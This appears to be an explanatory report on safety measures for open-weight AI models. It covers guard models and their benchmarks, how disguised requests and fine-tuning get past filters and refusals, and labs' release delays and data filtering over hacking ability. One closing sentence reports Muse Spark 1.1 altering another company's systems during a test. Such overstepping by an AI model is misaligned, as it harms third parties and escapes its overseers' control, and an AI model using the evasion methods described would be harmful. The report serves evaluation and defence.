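A low rate can result from a model failing to understand the request, as some in the study did. That does not seem to explain Qwen's result, since about 96% of the responses examined for the two models of this size were refusals. The Chinese open-weight model was the safer one in this comparison. A company choosing between them for Igbo speakers would need to test both in Igbo, whatever their developers had published about English.

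## Guard models: how they work and what they screen for

A company that finds its chosen model unsafe in Igbo, or too easy to jailbreak, can run a guard model alongside it as a filter instead of retraining it. This filter is usually a language model itself, often much smaller than the main one. Alibaba, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Mistral have all published the weights of at least one guard model.

### One request through both checks

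Suppose a shop runs its customer service chatbot on an open-weight model and filters requests with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A user writes that his former partner has moved away, and asks for a message that would trick her sister into revealing the new address. The shop's software sends this request to the guard model first. The guard returns a safety label and a harm category, which here might be "unsafe" and "personally identifiable information". The software can then reply with a stock refusal without running the main model.

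Suppose the guard wrongly labels the request safe. The main model writes an answer, and the software sends the request and the answer to the guard together. If the main model refused or suggested talking to a lawyer, the guard should label the answer safe. If the main model wrote the deceptive message, the guard may flag it this time. The guard only supplies labels, so the shop decides whether to block a flagged exchange, log it or send it to an employee.

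According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for Meta's guard model, checking requests catches problems earliest, while checking only answers gives the main model a chance to respond appropriately to a harmful request. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking requests reduced harmful output more than checking answers did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

### What Qwen3Guard looks for

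Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe two versions of Alibaba's guard. The generative version reads a whole request or answer and writes its verdict as text. The streaming version checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. Both come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use. They sort harmful text into nine categories:

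- violence, including instructions for making or using weapons
- non-violent crime, such as hacking, making drugs or stealing
- sexual content
- personally identifiable information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts, such as hate speech, harassment and discrimination
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation
- jailbreaks, in requests only

Qwen3Guard has no separate category for biological weapons, whereas Meta's Llama Guard 4 has one for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. A host therefore can't use Qwen3Guard's category labels alone to treat questions about pathogens more strictly than questions about knives.

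Qwen3Guard's political category suits China's content rules, but Zhao and colleagues define it fairly narrowly, as the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. It is less clear how closely the model follows this definition, because the standard instructions for each check give only the category's name. Llama Guard 4 also has a political category, which covers false information about how elections work.

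Alibaba tested this category on its own set of Chinese questions and answers. It reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only when a guard catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms. In its stricter setting, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on the questions, while Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9 and Google's ShieldGemma 13.0. These scores show that Qwen3Guard matches Alibaba's own judgement of what is sensitive, but not whether it also flags accurate statements that the Chinese government dislikes. A host outside China can set its software to ignore this category.

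Alibaba trained the generative version on more than 1.19 million examples, of which 27% were in Chinese, 22% in English and 10% in Korean. Some examples were paired, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. The researchers generated harmful answers with models that had no safety training, because safety-trained models rarely produce them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, so the guard's judgments largely reflect what those models classify as harmful. The labels agreed well with a small set labelled by people.

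Alibaba lists 119 supported languages and dialects for its guard model, but 13 languages make up about 94% of the training data. For many of the others, the guard relies on the underlying Qwen3 model's existing ability in those languages. On one test of harmful requests, the largest version scored 92.1 in English and averaged 83.9 across 30 less common languages.

### Why there is a third label

Most guards label text safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard can also label it "controversial", meaning whether it is harmful depends on the context or on whose rules apply. A host can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). A homework app for children might choose strict mode, and a writing tool for crime novelists loose mode.

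Few of Alibaba's examples were clearly borderline, so the researchers searched for more. They split the training data in half and trained two kinds of classifier on the first half, a strict kind that flagged more text and a lenient kind that flagged less. They ran both on the second half and labeled every example on which the two disagreed as controversial. Then they swapped the halves and repeated this. The label therefore reflects disagreement between classifiers, which may not match disagreement between people. The technical report is also inconsistent about which mix of safe and unsafe examples produced the stricter classifier, so anyone repeating the work would have to resolve that.

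Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on the mode. On requests from Aegis, a test set with strict standards, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On a more permissive set from OpenAI, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

### Checking an answer as it appears

Chatbots usually display an answer word by word. A guard that needs the whole answer must either delay it or let the user read harmful text before the check. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by adding two small classifiers to the final layer of a Qwen3 model, one to label the request and one to label each new token of the answer. To reduce false alarms, the system flags an answer only after two suspect tokens in a row.

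To train it, the researchers had to find where each harmful answer became harmful. They cut the answer off after each token, had several models continue it, and used the generative guard to classify the continuations. A token met the first condition if at least 85% of the continuations were classified as unsafe or controversial. Because some models will continue even a harmless opening in a harmful way, the researchers also had a larger Qwen model judge whether the text up to that token was harmful by itself. They marked the first token that met both conditions as the point where the answer became harmful.

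Zhao and colleagues tested the streaming guard on 813 answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. The guard first flagged harm in that sentence about 86% of the time. It had more trouble with the 569 examples that included written reasoning, where it detected the harmful material within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Streaming usually lowered accuracy by about two points, but the smallest version lost ten points on requests in many languages.

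### How to read Alibaba's scores

Zhao and colleagues report that the largest generative version of Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 on seven English tests of harmful requests. PolyGuard, a guard that other researchers built on a Qwen model, scored 87.0, and Llama Guard 4 scored 75.9. But the 90.0 average takes the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes on each test, and a host has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers. In either mode alone, Qwen3Guard averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard.

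Qwen3Guard's lead on English answers is more secure. Its strict mode alone averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best competitor. In Chinese, much of its lead comes from the political questions. It beats PolyGuard by 17 points on Chinese requests when those questions are included and by 5 when they are left out.

### How the other guards compare

*Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the model card for the guard from the French company Mistral, gives scores for five guards on the same tests. The last two columns of the table are simple averages of the card's F1 scores on five English sets of requests and six of answers. Mistral tested Qwen3Guard at 8 billion parameters, ShieldGemma at 9 billion and gpt-oss-safeguard at 20 billion.

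| Guard | Developer and year | Parameters (billions) | Policy | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba, 2025 | 0.6, 4 and 8 | Fixed, nine categories | 84 | 86 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, 2025 | 12 | Fixed, 14 categories | 74 | 72 |
| ShieldGemma | Google, 2024 | 2, 9 and 27 | Sources disagree | 61 | 53 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, 2025 | 20 and 120 | Written by the host | 86 | 84 |
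| Shieldstral | Mistral, 2026 | 3 | Written by the host | 88 | 86 |

The three best guards come from China, the United States and France, and only a few points separate them. Mistral had an interest in the result, and it averaged Qwen3Guard's two modes, whereas Alibaba had picked the better one. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper from the developers of another competing guard, also found Qwen3Guard well ahead of Llama Guard 4 on answers, by 81 to 64 in strict mode.

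Meta declined to publish a comparison with competitors' guards because those guards follow different policies. This is a fair objection to any such table, since a guard that applies its own policy correctly still loses points wherever the test's policy differs. Llama Guard 4, for example, treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as a hazard, so it would lose points on a test that counts such advice as safe.

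It is unclear how far a host can change ShieldGemma's policy. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026), the technical report on Mistral's guard, lists ShieldGemma as adaptable, while *TRACE* (2026) lists it as not supporting custom categories. Google later released ShieldGemma 2, which checks images. NVIDIA's newer Nemotron 3.5 guard accepts policies written by the host. In March 2026, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still described Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest guard model.

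### Policies that the host writes

Fixed categories suit some products badly. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental health platform. With Shieldstral, the host writes its policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The model assigns a number to each possible next word, and the guard turns the numbers for "yes" (*y*) and "no" (*n*) into a score between 0 and 1:

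*score = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ)*

Mistral flags anything that scores above 0.5. A host can lower this threshold to catch more harmful text, but this causes more false alarms. Shieldstral also checks images and can run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

To teach the guard to follow an unfamiliar policy, Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a similar one. For example, a passage might describe a kidnapping without physical violence. They then trained the guard to answer yes when asked about the first rule and no when asked about the second. On a test with newly designed categories, Mistral's Shieldstral scored 91.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1. Mistral built this test in much the same way as part of its training data, which probably helped Shieldstral, so OpenAI's lead is more convincing.

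OpenAI's guard takes a policy written in ordinary prose and reasons through it before giving a label. The host can read that reasoning to see why the guard flagged something. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports that the guard comes without a default policy, so it used its own policy to test the guard. The guard's accuracy therefore depends partly on how well the host writes the policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a harder test, in which the guard applies several policies at once and succeeds only if every label is right. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. Safety Reasoner, a guard that OpenAI uses internally and has not released, had the highest success rate at 52.2%.

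OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. In its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the open version when a company has few training examples and cares more about explainable labels than speed.

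### What the error rates mean for a busy service

A guard model's recall is the share of harmful text it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless text it flags. Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% for Llama Guard 4 on Meta's own English test of answers.

The table applies those rates to an imaginary service that produces 100,000 answers a day. The volume and the shares of harmful answers are illustrative.

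| Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers | Harmful answers that pass | Harmless answers blocked | Share of blocked answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 31 | 10,989 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 310 | 10,890 | 6% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3,100 | 9,900 | 41% |

In the middle row, the guard catches 690 harmful answers and blocks about 16 harmless answers for each harmful one it catches. False alarms outnumber correct ones because harmless answers are much more common, even though the guard is far more likely to flag a given harmful answer than a harmless one. A shop would probably see fewer false alarms, since test sets tend to contain more harmless text on sensitive subjects than ordinary customers write.

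Checking requests as well as answers would catch more harmful exchanges. If the two checks had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, only about 96 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges would get through, but the service would block about 20,600 harmless ones. In practice, a guard that misjudges a request is likely to misjudge the answer too, so the service would let more harmful exchanges through and block fewer harmless ones.

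### What independent tests found

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, none of whom works for a company that sells guards, compared 33 filtering systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O* (2026). In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests and 95.8% of harmful answers, and it flagged none of the 300 harmless examples in either set. At the 95.8% rate, it would miss 42 of the 1,000 harmful answers in the middle row. Its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1%, in which case it would block roughly 990 harmless answers.

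Waibl and colleagues left out borderline material, so these results cover only clear-cut cases. They also tested general-purpose models as guards by asking them to judge each text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of the harmful requests, statistically no worse than Qwen3Guard, but took almost four times as long. A company that already runs gpt-oss could therefore use it to check its own traffic.

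Disguised requests were much harder to catch. When the researchers wrote harmful words as pictures made of keyboard characters, the typical system detected only 11.6% of the requests. Filters built to detect jailbreaks also raised many false alarms, because they often flagged the disguise even when the request was harmless.

Other testers have found that the American guards miss many harmful items. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3, the predecessor of Meta's current guard, missed 35%. Both wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of harmless items. General-purpose models missed 18% of harmful items on average but wrongly flagged 33% of harmless ones. A host that mainly wants to avoid annoying its customers might reasonably prefer Google's or Meta's guard to a general-purpose model.

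High scores on public tests can also overstate how accurate a guard is on new prompts. Young (2025) tested ten guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. Its training data may have included some of the public prompts. The new prompts were probably also harder, since many presented a harmful request as academic research or company business.

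### Whether a guard makes the main model safer

A published guard protects only the services whose hosts turn it on, and there is little evidence of how many do. Llama Guard 4 had 76,428 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, as of May 2026, while gpt-oss-120b has had more than three million. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a cloud company can download a guard once and screen millions of conversations with it.

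Some guards also take work to adopt. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says that the company doesn't offer Shieldstral as an online service, so every host has to run it itself. This is manageable for a company that already runs its own models, but harder for a small company that rents one through an API.

Hosts can also pair a guard from one country with a model from another. A European bank could run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 behind Shieldstral, and a Chinese company could run gpt-oss behind Qwen3Guard. A good guard is therefore evidence that its developer can build a filter and is willing to share it, but only weak evidence that the developer's main model is safe.

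Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba tested Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, with and without a guard, mostly on disguised harmful requests. A larger Qwen model judged 47.5% of its answers safe without the guard. The rate rose to 85.7% when they added the streaming guard to a system that deletes flagged text and makes the model try again. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

A developer can use a guard during training to improve the main model itself. Zhao and colleagues did this by rewarding Qwen3-4B for answers that Qwen3Guard labelled safe. Its safety rate rose to 99.7%, but it refused 96.6% of the test requests. When they also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the model answered safely 86.5% of the time and refused only 5.3% of requests. Anyone who downloads a model trained this way gets the protection too, although fine-tuning could remove it. The researchers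 used only about 20,000 training examples, so it would be practical for a developer that already has a guard to do this before releasing a model, at least a small one.

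## Whether safety findings have changed what gets released

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model before publishing the weights can delay the release, train the model differently or keep the weights private, rather than only releasing a guard model alongside it. These decisions are often better evidence of a working safety process than a long model card, because the developer may give up sales, performance or its lead over competitors. This evidence can still be misleading, since a careful test may find nothing that needs changing and a company may hold a model back for commercial reasons.

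### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2, including practice at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this training.

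*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.ai meant to reward the model for discovering flaws, but the model improved even more at exploiting them. The scores in Z.ai's card show this difference.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find a known flaw and trigger it | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
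| ExploitBench | Build an exploit for a known flaw in a browser component | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Exploit flaws in 869 tasks | 29 solved | 105 solved | 181 solved | 216 solved |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the American models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. The Italian technology company noze points out in its blog post *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai apparently took the American models' ExploitGym scores from elsewhere, so the comparison is rough.

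During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It also announced that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Ordinary customers could apparently use GLM-5.3 too, since DeepLearning.AI's article listed subscription and API prices while the weights were still pending. Giving customers this access isn't necessarily a fault, because Z.ai can filter requests and close accounts on its own service.

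The same article reports that Z.ai had by then published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as the larger model. Z.ai's card for the larger model gives no hacking scores for Flash, so readers can't tell from it how much of the worrying hacking ability Z.ai had already released.

Z.ai published the larger model's weights on 25 August, three days early, after an eleven-day delay. The card lists the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores Z.ai gave before the release, so the review doesn't appear to have reduced the model's hacking ability. It may have improved the refusals, but these were cheap to remove, as the House chairmen reported.

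The card contains no refusal rates, jailbreak results or account of what the security partners found. Z.ai gives more detail about the benchmarks, listing the number of tasks, the software it used and which websites the model could reach. Z.ai also never published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, so outsiders don't know what result would have made it keep the weights private.

Z.ai did add a safety condition to the licence. According to noze, the text closely follows the permissive MIT licence, but companies that sell access to models and have revenue above 10 billion dollars in any twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The largest cloud companies already have security teams and can filter what their customers ask, so the condition adds scrutiny where it is probably least needed. A small host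 with no filters is exempt, as is anyone who runs the model privately. Flash has a plain MIT licence.

Z.ai's partners had only eleven days to find and fix flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, and have kept that restriction in place. Z.ai could also have tried to reduce GLM-5.3's hacking ability. All of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 came from the later training, so Z.ai could have repeated that training without the vulnerability tasks and measured the difference.

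### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two months later, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving Kimi K3 much more training. The model became better at finding and exploiting flaws as the training increased. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the increase to security material mixed into the general data for a middle stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

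Moonshot reported that its new model solved 81.0% of exploit tasks with the security material removed and 90.5% with it included. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the increase over Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. The new model still gained about 48 percentage points, compared with about 57 if the material had been kept. According to Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, Moonshot's explanation is that a model that gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long tasks also gets better at hacking, even if nobody trains it to hack.

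AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company did not claim to have made the model harmless. On Moonshot's test, Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but it scored lower after Moonshot curbed its hacking ability. The ranking may not hold on other tests, such as AISI's simulated networks, where Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5.

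Antipov warns that Kimi's 81% on Moonshot's private test doesn't mean it could break into eight out of ten programs, because it had a hint, three attempts and no strict limit on time or output length. These conditions affect how dangerous the score makes the model look, but they matter less for measuring the effect of removing the data, because both versions took the same test.

Moonshot may have had other reasons for the change. About a week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The proposal probably came too late to influence how Moonshot trained the model, although the company may have anticipated it. Whatever its motive, Moonshot measurably weakened its flagship and published the figures, which Z.ai had not done.

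Antipov's other objection is more serious. Moonshot has published no evidence about how hard it would be to use further training to restore what the company removed. Researchers have studied that question mainly in biology.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore than refusals

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still contain that information. Refusal training mostly changes when the model provides it, so an attacker only has to reverse that training, which can take few examples. If the developer removed the relevant texts before training, the attacker has to train the model on the subject, which requires much more material and someone who can choose it well.

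O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which made up about 8% of the main training data. For one model, they removed every flagged document throughout training. For another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared nearly half. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

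The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to making a weapon, such as how scientists modify viruses, but did not test whether the models could help make one. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on this version, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

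To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Earlier protections, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted substantially throughout. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that tries to scramble a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects. This difference matters to a company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers and doesn't want to make it dangerous.

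The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so a serious attacker could go much further. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this but expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time. The questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of protections stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A person who can find the right passage may not need much help from a model, but a capable model with a web browser could find and combine many passages that a novice would not know to look for.

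Filtering training data seems to work less well against harmful behaviour than against specialised knowledge. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive or try to comply with a harmful request without knowing rare facts, while knowledge of virology comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

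Later work has shown that filtering can fail and that developers can improve on it. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the model's missing ability with these viruses. A model may learn much of what it needs to know about viruses from the sequences of other organisms, which would make it hard to keep the model ignorant of viruses alone.

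In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering harder to undo, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Between ordinary training steps on filtered data, they inserted steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To make a 1-billion-parameter model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were meant to learn, but this trade-off improved as the models grew. The models were still tiny compared with Kimi, and results for predicting medical articles may not carry over to laboratory work.

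### Why Moonshot's removal may not last as long

Moonshot can't assume that the effects of removing material from later training will last as long as those of the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before their models had learned anything, while Moonshot started with Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks. The removal limits what the model learns later without erasing what it already knew.

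Hacking is also harder than virology to separate from useful skills. A programming assistant loses little if its developer leaves papers on modifying viruses out of the training data, but a model needs to understand how programs use memory both to fix a crash and to exploit one. Moonshot deliberately kept general programming in Kimi's training, so an attacker may only need to teach Kimi how to apply skills it already has.

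Moonshot could test this by training the released model on the removed material and reporting how much training it took to return to 90.5%. Outside researchers could try something similar with public security texts, but they would need a lot of computing power because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Until someone does this, Moonshot's figures are good evidence that the released model is somewhat less capable than it could have been, but weak evidence of how capable a skilled attacker could make it.

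### OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both a delay and data filtering for gpt-oss in 2025. It had already postponed the model once, in June, to continue research. On 11 July, days before the new release date, chief executive Sam Altman said on X that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and he gave no new date. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

OpenAI published far more about its testing than Z.ai did about the GLM-5.3 review. But even the worst-case version fell below the High threshold, so OpenAI had no reason under its own framework to withhold the weights. The delay therefore shows that OpenAI was willing to miss a launch date to finish checking, but not whether it would have cancelled the release after a bad result.

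OpenAI removed hazardous material, particularly on biosecurity, from gpt-oss's training data with filters it had first built for GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI, like Meta and others that mentioned such filtering in 2025, did not say precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Moonshot's comparison of two versions is more informative, though unconfirmed.

OpenAI's filtering seems to have had limited effect against a capable attacker, since the worst-case version of gpt-oss with a web browser still beat experts on long written questions about biological threats. The browser may have supplied some of the knowledge the filter removed, as the passages given to the model did in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI could have measured the filter's effect by comparing gpt-oss with a version trained on unfiltered data, but training a second large model from scratch would have been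 expensive. Moonshot's comparison was probably cheaper because Moonshot only had to repeat the later stages of training.

### What Meta opens and what it keeps closed

Meta has changed which models it publishes, but safety is only one of its stated reasons. In a July 2025 letter, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He told investors at about the same time that some models had become too large for most people to use, and that publishing them might mainly help competitors. He also said that Meta had never released everything openly and would continue to release leading open models.

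In October 2026, Meta opened Muse Spark Open but not the more advanced Muse Wonder. This would be strong evidence of a working safety process if Meta had published a finding that Muse Wonder was too dangerous to open. Its statement that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds explains why it opened that model, but not why it kept Muse Wonder closed. Meta can also charge for a model that only it controls, so keeping Muse Wonder closed may have cost it little. Moonshot gave up some of its flagship's ability and still published the weights, so its decision is easier to attribute to concern about misuse.

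Meta's plan to publish a successor to Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a test, gives some reason to doubt that safety findings change what gets released. Meta may have fixed the model's behaviour before deciding to publish the successor. To show that the incident affected the release, Meta would need to publish what it changed in the later version and how that version behaved in the same test.
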